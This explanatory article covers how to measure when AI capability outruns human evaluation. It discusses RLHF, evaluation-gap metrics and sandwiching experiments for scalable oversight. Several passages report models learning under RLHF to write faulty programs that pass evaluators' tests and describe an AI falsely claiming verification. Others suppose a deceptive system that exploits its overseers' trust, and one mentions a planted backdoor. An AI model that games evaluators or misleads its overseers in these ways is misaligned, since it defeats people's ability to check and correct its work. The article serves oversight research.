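# Measuring when AI capability outruns human evaluation of AI outputs

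## What it means to evaluate an AI's output

Evaluating an AI system's output means judging whether an answer, summary, proof, piece of code or other output is correct or good enough for its purpose. The evaluator may be one person, a group of people, or a second AI model used in their place. Developers rely on these judgments to train and compare systems, and users rely on them when they approve AI work before acting on it. Mistakes can become harder to see as systems take on harder tasks, so researchers have begun to test how accurate these judgments remain.

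In one test, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), ten university students experienced in Python judged whether Python programs written by a language model correctly solved programming problems. They had ten minutes per program and could read the code, write test cases and run the program on them. They then rated their confidence that the program was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. The students had a reason to try, because a correct verdict given with full confidence earned nine dollars and a wrong one given with full confidence earned one dollar.

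A developer could collect thousands of verdicts like this one and use them to train a model to write programs that people approve. The developer could also rank two models by how often people approve their work. ChatbotArena, a public website where users put a question to two models and pick the better answer, ranks models this way on a large scale. Wen and colleagues note that companies use its ratings to evaluate, train and advertise their models, although the raters are often anonymous and untrained, and often finish within a minute or so. Or the student might need a working program and approve this one in order to use it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on research done with AI agents, predicts that most errors will enter at this last point, when a tired researcher skims a plausible output and accepts it. The paper presents this as likely but does not measure it.

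AI systems already do much of the judging. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that when developers train a model to behave well, another AI usually judges its actions by comparing them with a written specification. People still have to decide whether the AI judge does this well.

### Ground truth and its price

To score an evaluator, researchers need a ground truth, which is a verdict better than the evaluator's own. The problems in the students' task came from APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. People had written those tests without a time limit, and a program that passed all of them counted as correct. In a pilot study, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, without large numbers or complicated text as input. A program that works on small inputs but breaks on large ones would pass the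 students' tests and fail the full APPS set.

Many tasks have no test suite, so researchers use expert judgment as ground truth. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) proposes experiments in which specialists judge the result at the end and give no help before that. For a reading task on long passages, Wen and colleagues relied on answers that three to five people had settled without a time limit, while their own evaluators had three minutes. Each of these methods takes more hours, scarcer people, or more people per item than an ordinary judgment. Even quick judgments of ten minutes each would take 5,500 hours for 33,000 items, a realistic number for training. The slower methods can still be wrong, since 34 tests can all miss the same bug, so ground truth in this field means the best reference that was practical to obtain.

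### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Nobody can write down the scoring rule for much of what people want from a language model, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers the rule from people's choices between outputs.

The standard method comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

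1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the model's answers. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt with an answer and returns one number, its estimate of how much the contractors would like that answer.
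3. The first model then wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts with no person rating them. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model so that high-scoring kinds of answer became more likely.

The reward model lets a limited number of human judgments guide many more training attempts. In his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, put the totals at roughly 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training attempts. He added that at that scale, people could have labelled every attempt by hand. Later training runs are far larger.

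The contractors also judged the finished models, and preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data showed about the same preference. This rules out the possibility that the model was fitted to particular raters' quirks, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that all raters make under similar conditions, because the new contractors would make them too.

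Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with known results. Human approval, and models trained to imitate it, therefore matter most for work that no program can check.

The recipe involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. Correctness is measured against ground truth, in this case whether the program passes all 34 tests. Human approval is the student's judgment after ten minutes. The training reward is an automatic score that approximates human approval, and it is the only one of the three that shapes the model during training. Lambert calls this reward "at best a proxy objective".

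Wen and colleagues measured how closely the reward, the students' verdicts and correctness agreed in the programming task. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated the students' habits with a simple rule that rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the APPS suite. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, this reward correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the students' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). Correctness correlated with the students' verdicts at only 0.49. The reward therefore imitated the students well, including their blind spots. A model can raise its reward by writing better programs or by writing programs whose faults the two easy tests don't catch. Wen and colleagues report that training pushed their models toward the latter, but others dispute this finding.

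### When checking is easier than producing

People usually trust human evaluators because checking a piece of work takes less skill and effort than producing it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, illustrates this with factoring. If someone multiplies two 1000-digit prime numbers and asks for the primes back, finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains more generally that a producer has to search a vast space of possibilities, while a checker only has to look at the one candidate the search found.

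Computer science has a formal version of the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. The class NP contains, roughly, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. This doesn't show that checking is easier in general, because NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

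Leike's essay uses everyday examples to argue that evaluating something is easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they couldn't play well, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. He also points to peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and a committee about twelve hours to review, yet two committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. The agreement figure is weaker evidence than the difference in hours, because committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance, and two committees can share an error.

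Researchers have directly measured AI systems checking AI work. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counts the searches and other tool calls that models make on hard web research questions. It finds that checking an answer usually takes fewer calls than finding it, and that the difference grows as questions get harder. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built on difficult mathematics, three models checked their own solutions step by step. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly. However, a model that approved every step without reading it would score exactly its share of correct steps, so the result shows little more than that the models check better than blind approval would.

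Checking a specific complaint about an output is easier than certifying that the output has no faults. If one test produces a wrong output, the student with the program knows within seconds that it is faulty, but three passing tests prove very little. Leike makes a related point in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, saying that people miss subtle bugs in a large body of code but can judge far more easily whether a suspected bug is real once somebody points to it.

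The checker's advantage shrinks or disappears in several situations, such as when the output is long. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking every factual claim in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and that following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing one's own. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* claims that reviewing a 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's reasoning. The paper gives no measurement to support this claim, and whether it is true surely depends on the script.

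Missing expertise has a similar effect. A buyer of food supplements cannot tell whether the capsules contain what is on the label without laboratory equipment, and Leike notes that the market is full of poor products. Lack of time matters too. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes with stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so they had to rely on an AI assistant for what they had not read.

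Evaluation is hardest when information is hidden, because the producer may know where a flaw is and the evaluator may not know that such a flaw can exist. Leike's example is a system that plants a secret weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of this technique would approve the code. Leike also grants that rewriting a suspicious program from scratch could be easier than finding the fault by reading it, if evaluators don't dare to run it.

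Preparation can make an output easier to check. Wei points out that reading code for errors is tedious, but that anyone who has a set of tests with good coverage can check a program quickly. The researchers had 34 tests that could check each of the students' programs in moments. The students had ten minutes and only the tests they thought of, so the same programs were harder for them to check.

### The capability gap and the evaluation gap

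The capability gap is how much more able a system is than its evaluator, on one task or in general. The evaluation gap is how far the evaluator's verdicts depart from ground truth, and researchers use several formulas for it. Either gap can be large while the other is small, so the capability gap is not a reliable measure of the evaluation gap.

Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests thousands of solutions, has worked on problems such as fitting eleven equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger one. Someone who could never find its arrangement can still confirm that the pieces do not overlap and measure the outer hexagon, although this does not prove that no smaller one exists. Mathematical proofs written in a formal language can be checked just as reliably, since a small program can verify each step, and as *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) puts it, "a proof checker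 cannot be flattered". In such cases, the capability gap may be very large while the evaluation gap stays close to zero.

The students' task shows the reverse. The programs came from a model with 7 billion parameters, small even in 2024. After RLHF, some of its wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that a student wrote. Wen and colleagues print one of these programs, which passed only about 27% of the full test suite. A trained programmer could have understood all of it, but the student missed its faults because they had little time and tested the wrong inputs.

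A system outruns its evaluators when it still makes errors and they can no longer tell those errors from correct work. Being better than the evaluators is not enough, because developers can still correct any errors the evaluators catch. Poor evaluation would do little harm if the system made no errors. In the extreme case, people approve wrong outputs as often as right ones, so their approval carries no information about correctness. Evaluators lose the ability to spot errors gradually, and they can lose it on one kind of task years before another.

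Attempts to keep human evaluation from falling behind AI capability are called scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues define it as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, rewards or critiques, even after the models reach roughly human-level performance. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for staff at the AI company Anthropic in late 2025, the difficulty is that people overseeing a system smarter than themselves cannot obtain ground truth. The essay said that this had not yet happened, and that reviewers needed help with records of a model's work only because the records were so long. Leike, by then at Anthropic, agreed in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, writing that people could still read and understand what models produced, but that nobody had solved the problem of what to do when they no longer could. Both are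 insiders' judgments, and neither gives error rates. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that as AI passes humans in more respects, it is becoming harder to understand exactly how capable the AI is.

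## Ways to put a number on the evaluation gap

Suppose evaluators judge 1,000 outputs from each of two AI models, and researchers know from ground truth which outputs are right. Model A is right on 500, and the evaluators approve 80% of its right outputs and 30% of its wrong ones. Model B is right on 800, and the evaluators approve 90% of its right outputs and 60% of its wrong ones. The verdicts fall into four groups.

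| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and approved | 400 | 720 |
| Right and rejected | 100 | 80 |
| Wrong and approved | 150 | 120 |
| Wrong and rejected | 350 | 80 |

Most measures of the evaluation gap combine these four counts in some way.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accuracy | (right approved + wrong rejected) / all outputs | 75% | 80% |
| False approval rate | wrong approved / all wrong | 30% | 60% |
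| Share of errors caught | wrong rejected / all wrong | 70% | 40% |
| Wrong share of approved outputs | wrong approved / all approved | 27% | 14% |
| Approval rate minus correctness rate | (all approved − all right) / all outputs | +5 points | +4 points |
| Accuracy gained over approving everything | evaluator accuracy − share of outputs that are right | 25 points | 0 points |

With model B, the evaluators are more accurate and a smaller share of what they approve is wrong. But they catch far fewer of the errors, and they are no more accurate than someone who approves everything without reading it. Whether B has outrun its evaluators therefore depends on the measure.

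### What each measure leaves out

Evaluator accuracy rises when the model gets better, even if the evaluators don't. It also mixes two things that Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separate with signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how well people pick a signal out of noise. The first is sensitivity, or how well an evaluator can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The second is the criterion, or how much doubt the evaluator needs before rejecting. The usual measure of sensitivity is

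d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of right outputs rejected),

where z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. In the example d′ falls from 1.37 to 1.03, so the evaluators did get worse at telling right from wrong. They also became readier to approve. With the sensitivity they had on model A, they would still have caught only 53% of B's errors if they rejected just 10% of its right outputs. On this calculation, more than half of the drop from 70% to 40% comes from their greater readiness to approve.

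That readiness may simply be a reaction to errors becoming rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labelling data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of the items, and pooling several people's verdicts did not help.

The false approval rate doesn't depend on how many outputs are right, but an evaluator who rejects everything has a false approval rate of zero. Researchers therefore need to report it alongside the share of right outputs that evaluators reject. *EduPanel* (2026), which describes an AI system that rates teaching videos, gives both figures. Human experts caught 44% of the errors planted in the system's ratings and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct ones. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues,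 2025) uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right outputs approved and the share of errors caught. In the example, balanced accuracy falls from 75% to 65%.

Planted errors are convenient because researchers know where they are, but they may be the wrong errors to test evaluators on. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that the chance of a false approval depends on the particular error as well as on the evaluator. An evaluator can be excellent at spotting random errors and still miss the kind a particular model tends to make, so researchers should measure the false approval rate on that model's own errors.

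Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They asked high school graduates to judge AI answers to difficult entrance exam problems, and chose the answers so that half were wrong. Participants who read an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 58% of the wrong answers, against 54% for participants who saw only the answer. Yet false trust was lower with the explanation, at 44% against 47%, because those participants also accepted many more right answers. Palod and colleagues claim that such explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation, but by their own formula the explanations reduced it. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so either difference could be due to chance.

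A better model can also lower this share while evaluation gets worse. The share fell from 27% with A to 14% with B, but it would have fallen to 9% if the evaluators had approved 80% of B's correct outputs and 30% of its wrong ones, as they did with A.

Approval rate minus correctness rate shows whether evaluators are too generous overall. But false approvals and false rejections cancel out, so if 80% of B's outputs were correct, someone who approved a random 80% of them would get a perfect score of zero.

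The accuracy gained over approving everything is the number of errors caught minus the number of right outputs rejected, divided by all outputs. For model B both numbers are 80, so the gain is zero. This measure also depends heavily on how good the model is. If the evaluators had caught errors and rejected right outputs at the same rates for B as for A, they would have caught 140 errors and rejected 160 right outputs, for a gain of minus 2 points. So the fall from 25 points to zero doesn't show that the evaluators got worse. Their verdicts on B still carry some information, since 86% of the B outputs they approve are right, compared with 80% of all B outputs. Zhou and colleagues compute a version of this difference problem by problem and call it the verification gain. In the example, the difference shrinks from 23 points for A to 6 for B.

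Calibration error measures whether evaluators know how reliable their own verdicts are. Bowman and colleagues sorted answers into five groups by stated confidence, centred on 25%, 42%, 60%, 80% and 100%. They took the absolute difference between each group's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right, then averaged the five differences. If 39% of the answers in the 42% group are right, its error is 3 points. An evaluator who said 60% every time and was right 60% of the time would have no calibration error, but couldn't tell which verdicts were wrong. Calibration can worsen while accuracy improves. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, an AI assistant raised people's accuracy on exam questions from 57% to 75%, but their calibration error doubled from 6 to 12.

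Measuring calibration error also requires evaluators to report their confidence honestly, and the way researchers pay them can discourage this. Wen and colleagues paid students $4 for a correct verdict and $2 for a wrong one if they claimed 75% confidence, and $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one if they claimed full confidence. A student who was 60% sure would expect $5.80 from claiming certainty and $3.20 from claiming 75%. The researchers acknowledge that the confidence ratings are not true probabilities.

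The share of gap recovered compares a method for improving supervision with a weak baseline and a strong ceiling:

share of gap recovered = (method − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline).

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced a measure called "performance gap recovered" in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels and measured how much of the gap it closed between the weaker model's performance and its own performance when trained on ground truth. A score of 0 means it did no better than the weaker model, and 1 means it matched its performance when trained on ground truth. The same measure could be applied to evaluators, with unaided non-experts as the baseline and experts as the ceiling.

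The result depends on which measure goes into the formula. Suppose experts would approve 95% of model B's right outputs and 10% of its wrong ones, while ordinary evaluators using an AI assistant approve 80% and 40%. The assistant raises the share of errors the evaluators catch from 40% to 60%, and experts catch 90%, so it recovers 0.4 of the gap. But the evaluators' accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, and experts reach 94%, so measured by accuracy the assistant recovers −0.29 of the gap. The ratio is also unstable when the gap is small. If the baseline and the ceiling are two points apart, a one-point error in the method's score changes the result by 0.5.

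### Choosing a measure for a decision

Someone who acts on approved outputs should look first at the share that are wrong, because this is the chance that any given approved output is faulty. An organisation should also count the faulty outputs that get through. Model B lets through slightly fewer per thousand than Model A, but if it were used ten times as much, it would let through eight times as many in total.

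The gain over approving everything helps us decide whether checking is worth the effort, once we have estimated how much harm each kind of mistake does. For model B, the evaluators reject 80 wrong outputs and 80 right ones. Their effort is wasted if approving a wrong output does as much harm as rejecting a right one, but clearly worthwhile if it does ten times as much.

When evaluators misjudge two models by the same amount, the errors cancel out in a comparison. Approval rates put B 29 points ahead of A, close to the true difference of 30, because the evaluators overrate A by 5 points and B by 4. If better evaluators removed the error for A alone, B would appear to lead by 34 points. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) describes this problem for AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, where more accurate scores can give a worse estimate of an improvement. It instead estimates the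 difference directly, using reference labels for both agents on a sample of tasks and an AI judge's verdicts on all of them.

In training, the kind of mistake an evaluator makes matters more than the number. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with imperfect automatic checkers, random errors mostly slow learning down, but errors that the model can learn to trigger can stop its progress or make its performance collapse. The most useful figure is therefore the false approval rate on the outputs that training will push the model towards, which a test on today's outputs can understate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes measuring an AI's incentive to argue for the truth by comparing the scores a judge gives it for defending the true answer and the false one. A judge may be fairly accurate and still reward an AI for supporting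 whatever the judge already believes.

Calibration error helps decide when to call in an expert, since evaluators can only refer cases they know they are unsure about. The best way to track whether evaluation is keeping up with AI over time is to measure both the share of errors evaluators catch and the share of correct outputs they reject. Comparing these two figures across models can still mislead if the models made their errors on different problems.

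### Comparing models on the same items

A better model usually eliminates errors on easy problems first, so its remaining errors are on harder ones. Suppose model A makes 300 errors on easy problems, where evaluators catch 90%, and 200 on hard problems, where they catch 40%. The evaluators catch 350 of A's 500 errors, or 70%. If model B solves all the easy problems and fails only on the same 200 hard ones, they catch 40% of its errors. The share of errors caught drops by 30 points, although the evaluators are as good as before on every problem.

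Comparing the models only on the 200 problems that both got wrong shows this, because the evaluators catch 40% of each model's errors there. If they had caught 60% of A's errors on those problems and 40% of B's, something other than the choice of problems would be making B's errors harder to spot. Wen and colleagues computed their false approval rates this way, on questions that their model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Zhou and colleagues used problems on which every model they tested had given at least one wrong answer. Even on these problems, one AI judge caught 68% of a weaker model's errors in mathematics and only 17% of a stronger model's. In *Hard2Verify*, the weakest model's errors were also the easiest for three AI judges to spot.

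The share of correct outputs that evaluators approve needs the same care. Zhou and colleagues found that AI judges recognise correct solutions more often on easy problems, partly because judges solve the problem themselves and reject a correct answer when it differs from their own wrong one.

Comparing models only on the errors they share leaves out the errors that the better model no longer makes and any new ones it makes where the older model was right. The comparison is useful for testing whether a model's errors have become harder to detect, but users face all the remaining errors, whatever made them hard to detect. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports an example from face recognition, where people review the matches that an algorithm proposes. Stricter security settings produced fewer false matches, but the remaining ones were harder for reviewers to detect.

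The evaluators' expectations also need to stay the same. If they judge B's outputs in a separate batch that has few errors, they may become less suspicious and miss more errors, even on the shared problems. Researchers can avoid this by mixing both models' outputs and hiding which model wrote each one. Evaluators should also see each problem only once, as in Wen and colleagues' study, because they may judge it better the second time.

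### Finding out why evaluators miss errors

When evaluators miss 60% of a model's errors, they may lack time, information or knowledge, or the outputs may be unusually convincing. Each cause needs a different remedy, but researchers can't identify the cause from the false approval rate alone. They have to change one factor and hold everything else fixed.

Researchers can test whether evaluators lack time by giving similar evaluators the same outputs and randomly assigning them different time limits. If the share of errors caught keeps rising with more time, the original limit was too short. If it levels off well below 100%, something besides time is also limiting the evaluators. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) ran a version of this test on an AI reviewer, using short financial reports with planted errors and limiting how many lines of the companies' accounts it could look up. The reviewer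 caught a third of the errors with one lookup, and further lookups helped less and less. It also checked more when researchers truthfully told it that errors were more common, so a test of time limits has to keep the error rate fixed.

Recording how long people spend checking is a weaker test. Wen and colleagues' students spent an average of 558 seconds on programs written after RLHF and 540 seconds on those written before it, which rules out that they tried less hard. But both averages are close to the ten-minute limit. Programs that needed fifteen minutes to check would have produced the same result, and only a longer limit could show whether the students needed more time.

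To test for missing information, researchers keep the evaluators, outputs and time the same and add one piece of evidence, such as a source document or a record of what the program did. Chen and colleagues did this with five AI judges that checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, with and without the restaurant's name on each review. The judges rejected correct recommendations much less often when the names were included. A false approval rate alone would not have shown that missing information was making them reject good work.

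An output can also be convincing because of how the model presents it. To test this, researchers can keep the answer and the evidence fixed and change only the explanation. Chen and colleagues varied the recommender's account of its own checking, from no account to a long one that falsely claimed to have verified the requirement that the recommendation broke. The judges still caught at least 99% of the errors, but as the accounts grew more detailed, the most affected judge went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. The judges always had the review that exposed each error, so the experiment doesn't show how they would react to errors they had no evidence against.

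Errors also vary in plausibility. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), researchers showed a model the same 1,929 questions paired with a plausible wrong answer, a clearly wrong answer on the same topic, or an answer to a different question. The model had tended to approve its own wrong answers, but it readily rejected the clearly wrong ones.

A more able model may make subtler mistakes even if training didn't shape it to convince people, so plausible errors alone don't prove that it did. A better test is to train two copies of one model, one on human approval and the other on ground truth, and compare how often evaluators accept their errors on problems both got wrong. Wen and colleagues trained a comparison model on ground truth and found that it misled people far less often when it was wrong. That model also became more correct, so a fair comparison has to use problems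 both models got wrong.

Finally, evaluators may not know enough. Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with each problem. Among those who saw only the AI's answer, people who said they knew the solution judged 80% of the answers correctly, compared with about 47% for the others. But people more often know the solutions to easy problems, so the difference may partly be due to problem difficulty. A better test has experts and non-experts judge the same outputs with the same materials and time limit. Because experts may also work faster, it gives a second group of non-experts extra time. If experts catch the errors and non-experts miss them even with more time, the non-experts lack knowledge. This test only works while experts can still tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, which is why sandwiching experiments use tasks where the model is more able than non-experts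 but less able than experts.

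## Sandwiching: testing oversight while experts can still check

Nobody can directly test a method for overseeing systems that are better than every expert, because nobody could score the result. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to practise before such systems exist. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than some people and worse than others. The less able people try to get good work out of the model without help from the more able people, who then score the result. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the two groups' abilities.

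Her main example was medical advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, but also outdated studies and bad advice from social media. It had learned to continue text plausibly, so a question about symptoms might get the answer a random internet user would give. The challenge is for people without medical training to get only sound advice from such a model, without consulting doctors or medical books. They might ask the same question in many ways and accept an answer only if it stays the same and comes with reasonable evidence. Doctors would then check the accepted advice.

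A company that wanted a good medical chatbot would hire doctors to rate its answers. Sandwiching rules this out because once a system is better than every expert, developers will have no better-informed people to hire.

### Three roles and two loops

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a research procedure with three roles. The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but lack the skill or knowledge to reliably do it or judge the model's work. The model has most of the skills the task needs but doesn't reliably use them. The experts can judge the work properly but act only as a reference.

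The model's role depends on a distinction between capability and alignment. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as further training on a moderate number of good examples, would make it perform well. They call a capable model misaligned if it performs poorly when simply asked to do the task. A model can be misaligned in this sense without having a harmful aim.

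In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by questioning it, training it or both, and stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then compare the result with a model they carefully supervised themselves. In the outer loop, researchers improve the oversight technique and run the inner loop again. They finish when they can say whether any technique of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often such techniques fail and how much harm the failures could do. The researchers want a technique that works the first time, on many tasks and with increasingly capable models, because the outer loop won't be possible for a system that is better than every expert.

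When readers discussed the proposal, Cotra wrote that little effort had gone into the problem and that nobody knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard. A critic replied that people had faced very similar problems for centuries without AI. For example, a business owner who knows no law has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. The critic expected that such an owner would usually get a much worse contract than an owner who is also a legal expert.

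Success also depends on what the model has learned. If it can distinguish good medical advice from bad but imitates both, clever questioning might bring out the good advice. If it has learned many medical claims but not how to tell which are true, no method of questioning will help, and someone with medical knowledge has to sort them.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version of sandwiching in 2022. Participants could question the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful.

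Both tasks used multiple-choice questions. One took them from MMLU, which draws largely on practice exams for school, university and professional students. The other took them from QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and allowed five minutes per question. The researchers hired five people for each task through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and paid them at least $20 an hour with no bonus for correct answers. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person from each task's results for doing far better than the others without help.

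Participants could ask the assistant anything. They could also press a button that erased its memory of the conversation, which was useful because the assistant tended to stick to its mistakes. After choosing an answer and stating their confidence, they saw the correct answer.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person without the assistant | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Vote of four people without the assistant | 66.0% | 50.0% |
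| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best condition | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On its own, the assistant performed best when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times per question and based its answer on the version a reward model picked. Votes from more confident people counted more.

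On both tasks, people with the assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. The best result without human–AI teamwork was 66.0% on MMLU, from the unaided vote, and 66.9% on QuALITY, from the assistant. With these as baselines, the share of the gap to the experts that the assisted vote recovered was

MMLU: (78.0 − 66.0) / (90.0 − 66.0) = 0.50

QuALITY: (86.0 − 66.9) / (93.5 − 66.9) = 0.72.

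The assisted vote closed about half of the gap on MMLU and 72% on QuALITY. One person with the assistant closed only about 39% on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY, so much of the improvement came from combining four people's answers.

The MMLU figure is very uncertain. With 100 questions in each condition, the 12-point gain over the unaided vote has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true recovery could be close to nothing or close to complete. The expert score of 90% is also only an estimate of what a committee of experts would achieve. If the true figure were 95%, the share recovered would fall to 0.41. The QuALITY result is more certain because the gain is larger and the 93.5% comes from people who answered the questions without a time limit.

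In their notes, participants explained how they did better than the assistant they relied on. On MMLU, they learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for facts and definitions before showing it the whole question, which one participant said kept false answers from influencing them early on. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and erased the conversation in between to expose contradictions. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story to verify them. The assistant was less useful for questions of interpretation, where it often invented details.

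### Confident errors

The assistant made people more confident as well as more accurate. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose by only 18 points. On QuALITY, confidence rose from 38% to 75%, but calibration error fell from 17 to 7 because people had been underconfident before.

Most of the assisted vote's errors came with 99% confidence, the highest possible. On MMLU, 84 of the 100 answers reached this level, but only 81% of them were right, so they included about 16 of the vote's 22 errors. On QuALITY, 89 answers reached 99% and 88% of them were right, so they included about 11 of the 14 errors. If an organisation had sent every answer below 99% confidence to an expert, the expert would have seen only about six of the errors on MMLU and three on QuALITY.

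This probably happened partly because the vote multiplied the probabilities that participants gave to each option. If two people both choose an option with 80% confidence, their combined confidence comes out at about 98%. That is reasonable if they make mistakes independently, but people who question the same assistant are likely to pick up the same mistakes. On MMLU, the assisted vote had a calibration error of 18, compared with 12 for assisted individuals.

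Bowman and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which careful questioning failed. The participant had to identify which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment, and the correct answer was authoritarian. The participant asked about the experiment in general, then asked in separate conversations whether the laissez-faire style and the authoritarian style had produced the most work. The assistant said no both times and praised styles that gave group members a say. It described authoritarian leadership once as producing moderate results and once as the least effective style, but it was consistently wrong on the main point, and the participant chose democratic leadership. Repeated questioning exposes errors that change between conversations, but it makes a consistent error look more credible.

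### What the result implies for stronger systems

Bowman and colleagues say that their results don't justify relying on their technique with more capable systems. Some people have still taken the experiment as support for an argument by induction, in which an AI system we can trust helps us oversee a slightly more capable one, that system helps us oversee a third, and so on. Bowman and colleagues don't claim this, and several features of the experiment support their caution.

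Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning worked. This seems to have had little effect on their scores, which rose only 0.7% on average between the first and second half of the assisted questions. But it meant they didn't have to decide whether their method was reliable enough to use, as real overseers will. Bowman and colleagues suggest that participants in later experiments should practise on a different task instead.

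Using answer keys in place of experts limits what we can learn from the experiment. A key marks one of four options as right. A doctor judging medical advice would also notice if it was incomplete, or if it was safe for most patients but dangerous for one. Experts could also have tried to get the best possible answers from the same assistant. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the remaining errors were due to poor questioning and how many to gaps in the assistant's knowledge.

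The assistant's errors were also accidental, and participants caught many of them because they were inconsistent or easy to check. A system that aimed to mislead could give the same false answer in every conversation, quote real passages selectively, or exploit the participants' habit of trusting it on facts. The experiment provides no evidence about such a system. Debate experiments come closer, since they make a model argue for a wrong answer.

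The results exclude the two best participants, who scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without the assistant. Those scores are higher than the accuracy of the other four people's assisted votes. Excluding them was reasonable because people who outperform the model don't count as non-experts. The researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating, but thought the two were probably unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. However, the remaining participants were then selected partly for doing badly without help, which makes it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help. The results therefore apply to people who are weaker than the model at the task, and five people per task is too few to say how common such people are.

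The capability gap was also small. On MMLU, the assistant scored the same as the average unaided person when asked directly, and its best score was slightly below the unaided participants' vote. The participants and the assistant seem to have known different things, so the experiment was more like colleagues helping each other than a person supervising a more capable system. On QuALITY, the assistant was ahead largely because it had the whole story and the people had five minutes. They could still understand any passage it pointed to, so checking its claims was much easier than finding the answer, which may be why they recovered more of the gap than on MMLU.

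The usual defence of such experiments is that success is necessary but not sufficient. If people can't get reliable answers from a cooperative assistant on questions with known answers, they are unlikely to get them from a deceptive system on open-ended work. This is mostly right, but a failure wouldn't prove the technique hopeless, because a better assistant might give better help. Bowman and colleagues had a more modest goal, which their experiment met. They wanted to show that careful people do badly on these tasks alone and much better with a model's help, so that researchers could start testing oversight techniques without waiting for stronger systems.

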